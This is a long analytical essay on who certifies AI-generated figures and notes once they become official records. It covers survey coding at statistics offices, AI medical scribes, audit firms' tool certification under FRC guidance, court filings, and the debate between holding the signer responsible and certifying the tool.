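# When an AI-produced figure becomes an official record, and who certifies it

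## How a number or note becomes a record that others rely on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft clinical notes, assign codes to survey answers, help auditors examine company accounts and write court papers. Their output is a draft until an institution accepts it as a record, so that other people may rely on it without redoing the work. Certification is the step between draft and record, in which a person or body vouches that the record, or the tool that produced it, is fit to rely on.

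Certification can turn an AI draft into a record that others rely on without changing a word. Suppose an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, writes that a patient has no drug allergies. The physician reads the note and signs it unchanged. A surgeon at another hospital may now rely on that line when planning an operation, and if it is wrong and the patient is harmed, a court may hold the physician liable.

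The burden of proof also shifts when a note becomes a record. US courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Counsel Stack reproduces in *Fed. R. Evid. 803*, makes an exception for records that a business or profession keeps as a regular practice. Once a witness or written certificate shows that the hospital made and kept the note in that way, the hearsay rule no longer excludes it unless the opponent shows that its source or preparation indicates "a lack of trustworthiness". An unsigned draft would probably have trouble meeting those conditions. Similar wording covers many records of public offices. The rule also makes an exception for market quotations, directories and other compilations that the public generally relies on, so existing reliance on them is a reason for further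 reliance.

Two copies of the same text can differ in official status. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors, published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) as a PDF and a web page. The web page opens with a warning that an AI tool converted it from the PDF and that no human has verified the result. The FRC tells readers not to treat the page as an authoritative source and sends them to the PDF for the "official and verified version". Even where the conversion was accurate and the wording is identical, the FRC vouches only for the PDF.

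### A statistic

Official statistics are figures that a public body publishes under a code of practice governing their methods and release. Statistical offices around the world share a common model for producing them, which the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes. UNECE's *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025) divides the work into eight phases, from specifying what users need to evaluating the finished product. An office may return to an earlier phase or run phases in parallel, and it may require formal sign-off before using one phase's output in the next.

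A respondent to a labour survey writes that they are a chef in the armed forces. Before anyone can count that person, the answer needs two codes from official lists: 5434 for the occupation and 84220 for the industry, defence. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is developing a tool for this step, described in the government's public account, ONS's *Survey Assist*. If the answer is too vague to code, a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it, writes a follow-up question while the respondent is still online, then uses the reply to pick the code. AI is therefore involved in two phases, measuring and classifying. *SOCbot* (2026), a working paper on the same problem, points out that surveys have usually kept these phases apart. The respondent describes the job, and the coding comes later, when it may be too late to ask a teacher, for example,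 what kind of school they work in.

Once the codes exist, programs and statisticians look for outliers, miscoded answers and duplicates. They also fill in missing values, weight the sample to represent the population, and calculate the totals. Statisticians compare those totals with earlier rounds and other sources, and someone approves the content for release.

Nobody signs off the individual codes. ONS plans to have clerks check the tool's codes only during testing, because there would be too many to check in live use. After testing, the tool's decisions "will stand". Respondents never see their codes and cannot appeal. ONS defends this by saying that the codes feed population totals and affect no individual. The analyst must make sure that those totals are reliable and plausible. This division of labour is reasonable, but it can miss errors in the totals. If the tool moved a few army cooks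 in every hundred from defence to catering, none of them would be harmed, and the resulting totals could still look plausible.

In the UK, a department's Chief Statistician or Head of Profession approves the methods, content and timing of its statistics, as well as new statistics and major revisions, under the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025). Producers announce release dates in advance, normally publish at 9.30am, and must correct errors openly and as soon as possible. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport states in its *Statement of code compliance* that its Chief Statistician signs off all its statistical outputs. The Department for Work and Pensions names Steve Ellerd-Elliott as its Chief Statistician in its *Statement of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2026), and wants official statistics to be the "authoritative source" whenever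 anyone quotes its figures publicly.

A producer can also choose to ask the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, for an assessment, the type of review that OSR's *Compliance reviews* reserves for accreditation requests. If OSR judges that the figures comply with the Code, they become accredited official statistics. Under OSR's *Accredited Official Statistics Policy*, they then carry a badge and join a public list, and OSR can withdraw the status later. In OSR's *What does it mean to be an accredited official statistic*, one of its head regulators calls accreditation "a shortcut" for users. Accreditation can take the form of a letter, such as one on OSR's *NHS England* page that confirms the status of cancer waiting times after the health service had dealt with four requirements from an assessment.

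Accreditation covers a series of statistics and how a producer makes them. It does not involve checking each new figure, and years can pass between reviews. *National statistics status of reported road casualties statistics* lists a first designation in 2009, a reassessment in 2013, a compliance check in 2019 and a short review in 2024 that extended accreditation to severity-adjusted figures. A language model used to produce a series could change several times between reviews that far apart.

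The Bank of England uses the ONS labour survey to judge the state of the jobs market (Reuters, *UK statistics body says it will decide in summer on launch timing*). But ONS lists Survey Assist as pre-deployment, with occupation coding still to be built, and the new survey it belongs to is not yet the official source. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) reports that a July assessment found the new survey unready and that a switch to it is likely in 2027.

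The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has long used relatively simple machine learning on reports of workplace injuries. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and fractured an arm. The report gets separate codes for the job, the injury, the body part, the event and the wet floor. A later BLS presentation shows that the bureau at first used the program only to review codes, then gradually let it assign them.

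France's statistical office, Insee, uses language models to relabel the data that trains its classifier. When Europe revised its list of business activities, many old codes split into several new ones, and Insee had about 1.4 million training examples that staff could not relabel by hand. *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026) describes choosing the new labels by a vote among three models. These labels matched those of human experts in 78% of about 30,000 test cases. A conventional classifier trained on the relabelled data reached about 80% accuracy, roughly the same as its predecessor on the old list. Official coding already had errors on this scale before language models. In Zambia, field interviewers assign the codes for the labour survey, and Rossow et al. (2025) found that a language model substantially outperformed them.

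### A company's accounts

In financial reporting, several parties act in turn, and the law separates their roles. A company's management prepares the financial statements. In the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company certify its annual and quarterly reports. An independent auditor then gathers audit evidence, the information it relies on to reach an opinion, and reports whether the statements as a whole are fairly presented "in all material respects". An engagement partner is responsible for the audit's planning, supervision and main judgments. Shareholders, bondholders and lenders use the audited statements.

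An auditor's opinion provides less assurance than many readers assume. *AS 1000* (2024), a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires auditors to obtain reasonable assurance, defined as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". They do this by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts, to "an appropriately low level". The standard gives no percentage for either level. An auditor who cannot collect enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the engagement.

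Auditors can use AI for drafting, estimating and checking. The FRC guidance covers language models that retrieve information, write and summarise documents, or critique another model's work. It also covers machine-learning components that flag anomalies or estimate provisions, the sums a company sets aside for probable costs. Such tools can examine every transaction where an auditor would once have tested a sample, although the evidence on each item may be weaker. Even good output can mislead an auditor who misunderstands what it covers. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises what it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

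### A clinical note

The medical route is the shortest. Unutzer describes the typical sequence in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*. The physician obtains the patient's consent, and an AI scribe records the conversation. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript. A model selects the clinically relevant parts and arranges them under the usual headings: what the patient reported, what the physician observed, the assessment and the plan. The physician reviews this draft and signs it electronically, and it enters the patient's chart.

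AI both transcribes and drafts the clinical note, and one person is responsible for checking it before it enters the record. No analyst compares the note with last month's, and no outside auditor gives an opinion on it. US Medicare rules require the person responsible for the patient's care to review and sign the entry, whether or not a machine wrote it. Clinicians who later treat the patient may have little else to rely on, especially where patients seldom see the same doctor twice.

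By Unutzer's account, physicians adopted AI scribes because paperwork was taking more than half of their time on shift. A scribe saves time only if checking a note takes less time than writing one, which puts pressure on physicians to rush the check, the only safeguard in this process. Unutzer rates the malpractice risk from any single note as low, since the model must make a serious error, the physician must miss it, the note must fall below the professional standard, and the patient must be harmed as a result. Over many visits, this will sometimes happen.

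### Court papers and exhibits

A lawyer or self-represented litigant drafts a motion or brief, sometimes using AI for the research and writing, then signs it and files it with the court. The clerk's office checks the filing's form, not its substance, so a false citation goes onto the docket as easily as a true one. The other side must then respond to the filing, and the judge may use it. Signing carries legal duties, so courts question the signer about an invented case.

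A party offering a document or data file as an exhibit must authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. The other side may object, and the judge admits or excludes it. Admission allows the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, to consider the exhibit, but does not establish that its contents are true. AI can do the measuring, classifying or estimating when the exhibit is machine-generated evidence, which is a computer system's output offered as proof of a fact. Whether such output needs its own reliability test is still disputed.

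US rulemakers have already had to adjust these rules for the volume of digital records, loosening one requirement and narrowing an exception. The Advisory Committee on Rules of Evidence (2016) backed amendments, in force since December 2017, that let a qualified person authenticate certain electronic information by certificate instead of testifying in court. The same package narrowed an old exception for "ancient documents". *Rule Changes Make It Easier to Authenticate ESI* (2018) notes that, under this exception, a document that turned twenty gained a degree of trust that "it did not have one day earlier". This did little harm while the exception rarely came up and concerned paper, but the rulemakers limited it to documents from before 1998 because it could otherwise have applied to a vast stock of digital files.

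### How a language model differs from a fixed program

Institutions have relied on machine output for generations, and nobody asks an accountant to redo a calculator's sums. A calculator applies a fixed rule, so the same input gives the same answer every time. Ordinary software is more complicated and has bugs, but the same input generally triggers the same bug, so testers can reproduce it.

A language model builds its answer piece by piece. At each step it computes probabilities for what could come next, and the system picks one of the likelier options. Two runs on the same input can therefore differ, though operators can lower a setting called the temperature to make the output more uniform. For a tester, one correct answer is more like a sample from a range of possible answers than proof that the model will always respond that way.

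The errors also look different. The FRC sorts them into five kinds: hallucination, omission, distortion of meaning, faulty reasoning and inconsistency. A hallucination is content that the model made up, with no basis in its source material. An omission is something the source contained and the record needed, but the draft left out. The FRC traces these errors partly to limits on how much text a model can take into account at once, and partly to a lack of "true understanding". The last point is open to dispute, and the best current models reason far better than the phrase suggests, but the errors are still hard to spot. A broken calculator tends to produce an obviously absurd result, whereas a hallucinated sentence can read exactly like a true one. A reviewer can spot an omission only by knowing what the source contained.

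Designers can limit what the model decides. Survey Assist first looks for a direct match in the official list, which it finds for "primary school". If there is no match, as with "school", the software searches for similar descriptions and passes the candidates to the model. Insee gives its models only the new codes that the official conversion table allows for each old one, because choosing freely among 732 categories would make hallucinations more likely. Accuracy was about ten points lower without the table. Designers can also have an ordinary calculator program do the arithmetic, or have several models attempt the same task. The FRC believes some risk of deficient output will always remain.

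Finally, the model may change without any decision by the institution that uses it. A statistical office that writes its own coding program decides when to change it, but Survey Assist runs on a model from Google, which updates its models on its own schedule. ONS names Gemini 1.5 Flash and mentions a possible move to Gemini 2.0, and Google has since superseded both. ONS therefore plans to rerun the tool on a fixed set of expert-coded answers whenever the model changes and compare the results.

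### Five views and four questions of fact

There are five main views on who or what should certify AI output.

- The signer, the named person whose signature or approval turns a draft into a record, should answer for it, whatever tool produced the draft.
- The institution should test and approve the tool separately for each use case, meaning one stated task.
- Experts should judge a validation sample, a set of randomly chosen cases, so that the published figure rests on a measured error rate.
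- An outside body should test whether the system is reliable before anyone relies on its output.
- The record should show which parts a machine produced, and the institution should keep the drafts so that a later reader can trace an error.

An institution can combine these approaches, and some already do. People disagree about which one to rely on most, and much of that disagreement is about facts. Do the people who sign catch the errors, or do they miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs? Do penalties stop people from certifying what they have not checked? Does a tool that passed its tests stay reliable as the model, its inputs or its users change? Can anyone find and undo a certified error after other people have relied on it?

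## The view that whoever signs the record answers for it

On this view, the signer answers for the record however it was drafted. A lawyer is responsible for a false citation whether it came from a trainee, a textbook or a language model. Much of the law on signatures already works this way, so supporters ask for few new rules and mostly want institutions to keep enforcing the ones they have.

### The case for the signer

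Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, shows how an existing duty can cover a new tool. Physicians employed human scribes long before AI ones, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the scheme, does not require a scribe to sign the note. Under CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), the physician's signature alone affirms that the note "adequately documents the care provided". CMS had to do little more than clarify the rules for AI scribes. According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a July 2025 CMS fact sheet clarifies that a clinician must sign to authenticate a record that another party transcribed, including AI or dictation software. CMS did not have to set an accuracy threshold or keep up with new models.

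A single signer also gives an injured person someone to go to. A developer trains the model behind an AI scribe, a second company builds the scribe, and a hospital department installs it, so each can blame the others after an error. The patient has probably never heard of any of them, but both the patient and the licensing board know the name of the physician who signed.

The best argument for this view is that the signer has knowledge of the particular case that no general test of the tool can replace. An engineer who has run an AI scribe on thousands of recorded visits may know how often it invents a diagnosis, but cannot tell which of today's notes contains an invented one. The physician can, having been in the room. Something similar is true of a lawyer who knows the client's story, or a finance chief who knows that the company has just lost its largest customer.

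### What each signer asserts

Signers' duties vary more than the general principle suggests. Under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer or unrepresented litigant who presents a paper to a US federal court certifies, among other things, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous case for changing it. They also certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are identified as likely to have it after further investigation. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who cites an invented precedent, sincerely believing it is real, therefore still breaches the rule if a reasonable inquiry would have exposed it.

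The classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc., et al* (1991), which applied an earlier wording of the rule. Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors in them to catch copyists. It accused a one-man competitor of reproducing ten of these errors. The trial judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten listings contained no error. An employee had compiled the list by comparing the directory with old questionnaires, assuming the questionnaires were right, but some contained mistakes that the company's proofreaders had since corrected. The Court held that signing "is no longer a meaningless act; it denotes merit", that the signer's responsibility is "personal, nondelegable", and that good faith was no defence.

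Company executives sign a broader certification. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report. They also certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue or misleading statement and the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They accept responsibility for internal controls, the procedures that keep the company's figures accurate. They certify that they have designed these controls to bring material information to their attention and have evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report.

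Section 906 is a criminal provision that appears in the U.S. Code as *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. It requires the same two officers to state in writing that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The statement is not limited to what the officers know, but the criminal penalties apply only to an officer who knows that the report falls short.

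A physician who signs a Medicare note makes a more modest claim, since a note can document care "adequately" and still get a detail wrong. Medicare claims reviewers use signatures mainly to establish who was responsible for the care and to settle doubts about whether a document is genuine. If a signature is missing, the physician can often supply a signed statement afterwards. In CMS's model wording, the physician attests that the information is "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge", which is a stronger claim than signing the note would have been. Reviewers accept the statement whatever its date, unless a rule required a signature by a certain point. A statement signed months later may satisfy an insurer, but it gives a surgeon little reason to think that anyone read the draft on the day.

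The main text for auditors is International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 220, which covers quality in a single audit and has a UK version. It gives the engagement partner overall responsibility. The partner may assign work to others but must stay involved enough throughout the audit to determine whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. *AI-related risks in audit*, an article by two lawyers at Kingsley Napley for members of the accountancy body ACCA, applies this to AI and concludes that both the firm and the engagement partner "remain fully responsible for audit quality".

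### Who holds the view now

The FRC's AI guidance, released in March 2026, leaves this principle unchanged. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), "the human auditor is always accountable". Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures* quotes Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, as saying "You can't blame it on the box." Babington said that those accountable are "the firms and Responsible Individuals". A Responsible Individual is someone whom a UK audit firm authorises to sign audit reports on its behalf.

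In June 2026 the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), a group of five professional bodies, published a similar text in draft for consultation, its *Statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The five bodies have over 285,000 members in the UK and Ireland, according to ICAEW's *CCAB launches AI hub*. The draft covers accountants in business as well as those in public practice. Under it, using AI "does not diminish the personal responsibility or accountability" of the accountant. An accountant who delegates a task to an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps with little supervision, still answers for the outcome.

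CCAB applied this principle to its own document, which it drafted with AI. Its ethics group gave several AI tools an earlier CCAB statement as a template, links to the international ethics code, and a first draft of its own. The group then merged and refined the results, and specialists at each member body checked the text. They missed a typo, "the took" for "the tool", which is more typical of human typing than of a language model. CCAB accepts entire responsibility for the content, but a page earlier it states that it "will not be liable for any reliance" on the document. Such disclaimers are routine, and the FRC's guidance has one too, though a physician could hardly add one to a patient's chart. They let an organization accept responsibility for a document without agreeing to pay for mistakes in it.

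The law firm Beale & Co, which advises these professions, also describes professional bodies as moving towards a shared position that AI may assist but the professional remains responsible. Unutzer reaches the same conclusion for medicine from existing malpractice law, under which courts already treat competent record-keeping as part of a physician's duty to the patient.

### When a signature gives a reader reason to trust the record

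Imagine a manager who signs two hundred forms an hour without reading them. A court could hold the manager responsible for every one, yet nobody would have any more reason to believe what the forms contain. Whether a signer is answerable and whether the signature is informative are separate matters. For a signature to tell a reader anything about the content, four conditions have to hold:

- The signer can judge the content.
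- The signer has the source, meaning whatever the record is supposed to reflect.
- The signer has time to compare the two.
- The signer is free to refuse.

Existing rules reflect these conditions in places. The CCAB draft requires accountants to understand a tool's limitations and forbids them to associate themselves "recklessly" with output they have not adequately validated. It lists pressure to meet deadlines with unchecked AI output as a threat to ethical conduct. If safeguards cannot reduce such a threat to an acceptable level, the accountant must decline or stop the work. The FRC warns that an auditor who lacks technical knowledge, or does not understand a task's purpose, may let an AI system proceed when it should stop.

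The outcome in *Business Guides* depended on the source used to check the facts and the time available to check them. The employee who drew up the list checked it against questionnaires that were wrong. The company's law firm was not blamed for the first filing because it had reason to think the matter urgent and relied on an experienced client. The Supreme Court approved of placing the blame on the party better able to check the facts.

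Before AI, a signer who had also written the record met the first three conditions almost automatically. A physician who writes up a medical visit has to recall it, form a view of it and spend some minutes on it. When an AI scribe writes the record, the physician's signature looks the same, but a reader can no longer infer from it that the physician did any of these things.

### An AI-drafted clinical note

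A physician can plainly judge a note about their own patient, but checking it against its source is harder. The source is the conversation and the examination, which the physician remembers less well after seeing fifteen more patients. If the clinic keeps a recording or transcript, the physician can use it to check what people said aloud, but it will not contain a finding that the physician saw or felt and never mentioned.

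The weak point of this view is the time that checking takes. A physician who sees twenty patients a day and checks each draft for two minutes spends forty minutes a day on checking. Elizabeth Vainder, a paediatrician who uses an AI scribe for some visits and has helped develop templates for one, reports in *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026) that drafts sometimes contain small details nobody mentioned in the room, and that these are easy to miss when a clinic is moving quickly. The mother of one of her patients requested her own records before seeing a specialist and found a history of breast cancer, which she had never had. The mother's physician had been using an AI scribe and had not caught the entry before the chart became final. This is one second-hand story, and it doesn't show how often such errors happen. But in this case the false diagnosis stayed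 in the chart even though the physician who signed it was well placed to know it was false.

Physicians are usually free to delete a sentence from a draft or write the note themselves. But this takes up their evening, especially if the clinic has booked extra patients on the assumption that the scribe saves time. Leaving the note unsigned is risky too, because Medicare may deny a claim when the record lacks a proper signature.

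A signed AI draft can be good evidence when the visit was simple, the draft was short and the physician was not rushed, but someone reading the chart cannot see whether any of these conditions held.

### An AI-estimated loan-loss provision

A loan-loss provision is the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects borrowers not to repay. In the simplest calculation, the bank multiplies the amount lent by the probability that a borrower defaults and by the share of the loan it loses after a default. If a bank has lent $1 billion, and its machine-learning model puts the probability of default at 2% and the loss after a default at 40%, the provision is $8 million. If the true probability is 3%, the bank needs $12 million and has overstated its pre-tax profit by $4 million.

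The finance chief who certifies the accounts cannot find this error by reading loan files. Among a hundred borrowers, the two probabilities imply two or three expected defaults, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among ten thousand, they imply 200 or 300. That gap would be hard to miss, but it appears only after the borrowers have defaulted, and by then a recession might explain it just as well. A physician can check a note against a past visit, but the finance chief has past defaults, current loan data and an economic forecast, none of which contains the correct figure.

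The finance chief can still judge whether 2% looks plausible beside last year's figure or those of other banks. Specialists can spend weeks testing the model before the report is due, which is more time than a clinic allows. The finance chief also has some freedom to reject the estimate, since banks often adjust a model's output by hand when managers believe it has missed something. But a low provision raises profit, and executives' bonuses may depend on profit, so they have the least reason to reject an estimate that is too low.

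This signature is therefore mainly evidence about the bank's procedures. Section 302 suits that role fairly well, because much of the certificate concerns internal controls. The engagement partner adds a second opinion. Auditing standards let the auditor test how the bank made its estimate, produce a separate one, or check what has happened to the loans since the year end. A separate estimate adds less if the auditor's model was trained on the same past defaults as the bank's, because both would probably miss the same change in borrowers' behaviour.

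### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to relying on signers is that they may take the blame for a system they have little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern, which she named the "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 paper of that title. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the reputation of the organisations behind it.

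Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but it led operators to think the valve had closed. Many accounts blamed the operators. Elish also discussed Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand while the instruments gave confusing readings.

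Vainder writes that "a physician in the loop", a phrase companies use to sell medical AI, sounds like a safeguard but also settles who is responsible for the output. She asks whether developers should share responsibility for errors that their systems introduce.

The comparison with pilots and reactor operators is limited, because they had to work out what was wrong in the middle of an emergency, while a physician can leave a draft until the evening and change any word of it. The objection is also weak for a chief executive, since few people have more control over how a company produces its figures. It is strongest for employees who sign on a schedule and with a tool that someone else chose. For them the objection is about fairness, but it also matters to patients, because a hospital that can close each case by reprimanding the physician has less reason to find out why its scribe keeps producing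 false diagnoses.

### Making employers supply the missing conditions

Defenders of the signer can reply that the law should then put pressure on whoever controls the conditions. Several rules already do this. Section 302 places the duty to build controls on the two executives who can order them built. The Supreme Court read the old Rule 11 as applying only to the individual lawyer who signed, but since 1993 the lawyer's firm has normally shared responsibility for a violation. The FRC holds audit firms accountable alongside the individuals, and a separate UK standard requires each firm to run a quality management system. Medicare's manual makes both the person whose name is on an electronic signature and the healthcare provider responsible for the authenticity of the information attested to.

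An employer that uses an AI scribe could teach physicians the tool's typical errors, make the transcript easy to access, schedule time for checking, and let staff reject drafts without penalty. It could also set the scribe to write shorter notes. Vainder finds short drafts safer because they are easier to review, although they are also more likely to omit something.

The reply is sound in principle, but the present rules are not enough to make it work. Medicare's signature rules contain nothing on how much time a physician should get to review a note. The CCAB draft suggests internal controls, staff training and outside assessments of AI tools, but it is written for accountants, many of whom cannot impose these on an employer. If the employer does not adopt them, the accountant has to turn down the work. Audit firms have more explicit duties, but Board Agenda reports that when the FRC reviewed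 six large firms in 2025, it found that none monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. The FRC has since decided to carry out fewer formal inspections and rely more on the firms' own quality systems.

The other difficulty is that every minute employers allow for checking reduces the time the tool saves. Checking may still be worthwhile for a clinical note, but a labour survey has too many machine-assigned codes for anyone to check in live use. For such a survey, a Chief Statistician can vouch at most for how the office tested the tool and measured its errors.

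## The view that the tool should be certified for each use

On this view, an institution should measure how often a tool makes errors at a stated task before anyone relies on its output, and use the results to decide how much of that output people have to read. Most errors in AI drafts come from the system, which includes the model, its instructions, the documents it can search and the software that connects them. Correcting one draft does not change the system, so the same error can appear in the next draft.

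Suppose an AI scribe invents a finding in one note out of every 200. A physician who signs twenty notes a day will sign such a note about once every two weeks, too rarely to notice a pattern. A hospital that tests the scribe on 2,000 recorded visits should find about ten such notes, and may notice that most of them come from visits with an interpreter. It can then ask the supplier for a fix, stop using the scribe for those visits, or warn physicians about them.

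Most supporters of this view would keep signatures. They treat human review as one safeguard among several and would concentrate it where tests show the tool is weak. Testing can also cover output that no signer could check by reading it, such as a bank's loan-loss provision or a hundred thousand survey codes.

### How an audit firm would certify a tool

The FRC describes its March 2026 guidance as the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI, and says it was not a response to problems found in audits. The FRC addresses the guidance to the central teams that build tools at audit firms. *The risks and rewards of AI*, by the law firm RPC, calls the guidance non-prescriptive, and most of the FRC's advice consists of things a firm "may" do.

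The FRC divides the risks to an audit into three:

- **Deficient output.** The tool produces something wrong or incomplete. The fault may lie in the request. An auditor might ask a tool to assess each of a company's controls separately and add up the results. Nobody has asked it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the total may make the company's controls look stronger than they are.
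- **Misuse of output.** The output is sound, but the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it, for example by treating a list of possible risks as a finished risk assessment.
- **Non-compliant method.** The output is sound and the auditor follows the firm's instructions, but the instructions themselves fall short of auditing standards. A firm might, for instance, overrate the evidence from a tool that looks briefly at every transaction.

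An accuracy test alone would catch only deficient output. The FRC therefore also wants firms to train staff in what a tool's output covers, and to have the people who write the firm's audit methods work with those who build the tools. It suggests that certification may include checking the method against auditing standards.

The FRC gives a further reason to test a system as a whole, which is that a firm could miss some problems by testing each component separately. Information can lose its meaning as it passes through components, even when each one works as intended, and a later component can magnify a small early error. An AI agent working through a long task may repeatedly compress its instructions to save space, until it is pursuing a slightly different goal.

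A firm certifies a tool for one use case at a time and decides how broadly to define each one. "Summarising documents" would need one large certification, while "summarising board minutes" and "summarising leases" would need two smaller ones, which might share some tests. The narrower definition gives an auditor more useful information, because a tool that handles minutes well may still mishandle the break clauses in a lease.

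To certify the tool, a firm can examine its inputs, architecture and outputs. The inputs include the model's training data, which suppliers usually don't disclose, and prompts, the instructions given to the model. The firm can evaluate prompts that its specialists wrote in advance, but not those that an auditor will write later. If the tool searches accounting standards or earlier working papers, the firm can check that these are complete, accurate and properly catalogued.

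The firm examines the architecture to judge whether the tool's design suits the task. It might check that the tool does arithmetic with a calculator component, or that a person reviews the work before an early mistake can spread. Here too, suppliers may not disclose how their components work.

Because of these gaps, testing the output matters more than it would for ordinary software. The FRC suggests testing a wide variety of cases, including ordinary and unusual ones, because it is hard to predict where a language model will do badly. It also suggests cases that test for known faults, such as overconfidence. Many results will be judgements about quality, so graders need written criteria to keep them consistent, but the FRC does not set a pass mark.

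### Trading test results against review

How much later review is needed depends partly on the test results. The FRC accepts that less review may be appropriate if a tool consistently does well and staff know how to use it. More may be needed if auditors write their own prompts, because the test results are then a less reliable guide to what will happen in use.

The FRC also accepts a higher risk of errors in the output if the overall audit would still be safer. If a company has 3,000 sales contracts and five contain an unusual refund clause, an auditor who carefully reads thirty contracts would probably miss the clause. A tool that examines all 3,000 and overlooks one such clause in ten would probably find at least four of the five. The tool makes more reading errors than the auditor, but the clause is less likely to go unnoticed.

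This trade-off is the most attractive part of the view, since it gives firms a reason to improve their tools and lets them direct scarce expert time to the weakest ones. It also makes the tests more important, because a firm that overestimates a tool will review its output too lightly.

Certification does not last indefinitely. The FRC lists five reasons why a firm may choose to certify a tool again:

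- An update to a component or an input materially alters the tool's performance.
- The firm wants to use the tool for a materially different task.
- Someone observes problems with its performance.
- Auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies change.
- A certain amount of time has passed.

The FRC does not say how much time. After an update, a firm often cannot tell whether a tool's performance has changed without rerunning at least some of the tests. The FRC therefore advises firms to control which version of each component is in use and to monitor tools after release. Before fully certifying a tool, a firm can give it to a few teams, which often carry out the full normal audit procedure alongside it. Most of the evidence so far on how well tools perform after certification comes from fields other than auditing.

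### Summarising a year of board minutes

ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* (2026) advises auditors to start with the guidance's worked examples, because the rest takes time to digest. One example covers board minutes, which auditors read for signs of trouble. A hypothetical audit firm builds a tool to summarise a year of minutes and point out the most important parts.

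Ordinary software first splits the minutes into sections and gives each a permanent label. A language model then summarises each meeting separately. Next, it searches the whole year's minutes for themes that no single meeting would reveal. A dispute with a supplier might get one line each in March, June and October, and seem serious only when someone reads the three together. Finally, the model combines the meeting summaries and the themes into one summary.

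Specialists write the prompts, which instruct the model to include any matter whose relevance is unclear, to add nothing that is absent from the minutes, and to cite the labelled section that supports each statement. The FRC expects the citation requirement to make the model less likely to invent things. The citations also help the auditor find the passage to check.

The firm intends to use the tool throughout its UK practice, so the firm tests it on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors. Early tests find some faults, and the specialists revise the prompts. The firm then certifies the tool even though it is not perfectly accurate.

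The firm can tolerate some errors in the summary because the auditor still has to read the minutes. The auditor checks the summary against them for accuracy and completeness, and looks more closely wherever the summary conflicts with what the team already knew or affects the risk assessment. The firm would have set a stricter standard for the tool if it had dropped this requirement. It considered building a more complex system that might have made a lighter review sufficient, but doubted that current models could be consistent enough.

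An auditor might mistake the summary for a complete account of the company's year and skip other work, so the firm uses training to address this misuse. It considers the risk of a non-compliant method low because the tool supplements a review that auditors already had to carry out. The audit file records that the team used the tool and how the output affected its work, while the firm keeps the test results and other technical documents centrally.

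This is a cautious use of AI, and it may not save much time, because the auditor still reads everything they would have read before, plus a summary. The gain is mainly in knowing where to concentrate. The firm has also allowed for some errors on the assumption that auditors will read the minutes properly, but auditors who have a fluent summary may skim them. If many do, the firm has certified the tool to too low a standard, and its tests won't detect the problem.

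The FRC's other example relies much more on testing. Auditors often check revenue by examining a sample of contracts, and here a tool chooses the sample. The model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as refunds or contingent payments, and assesses harder questions, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. A calculator turns the results into a risk score. The auditor then tests every contract that scores above a set threshold.

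Nobody checks the tool's classification of each contract. The auditor considers whether the overall selection fits what the team knows about the company, and watches for signs that the tool has missed something. The FRC therefore treats performance in testing as "a good proxy" for performance in use. The hypothetical firm tests each prompt separately and then the whole tool. It also includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts, to see whether the tool refers them to a person. The firm can lower the threshold to allow for mistakes, but auditors then have more contracts to test.

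### The American rules on audit evidence

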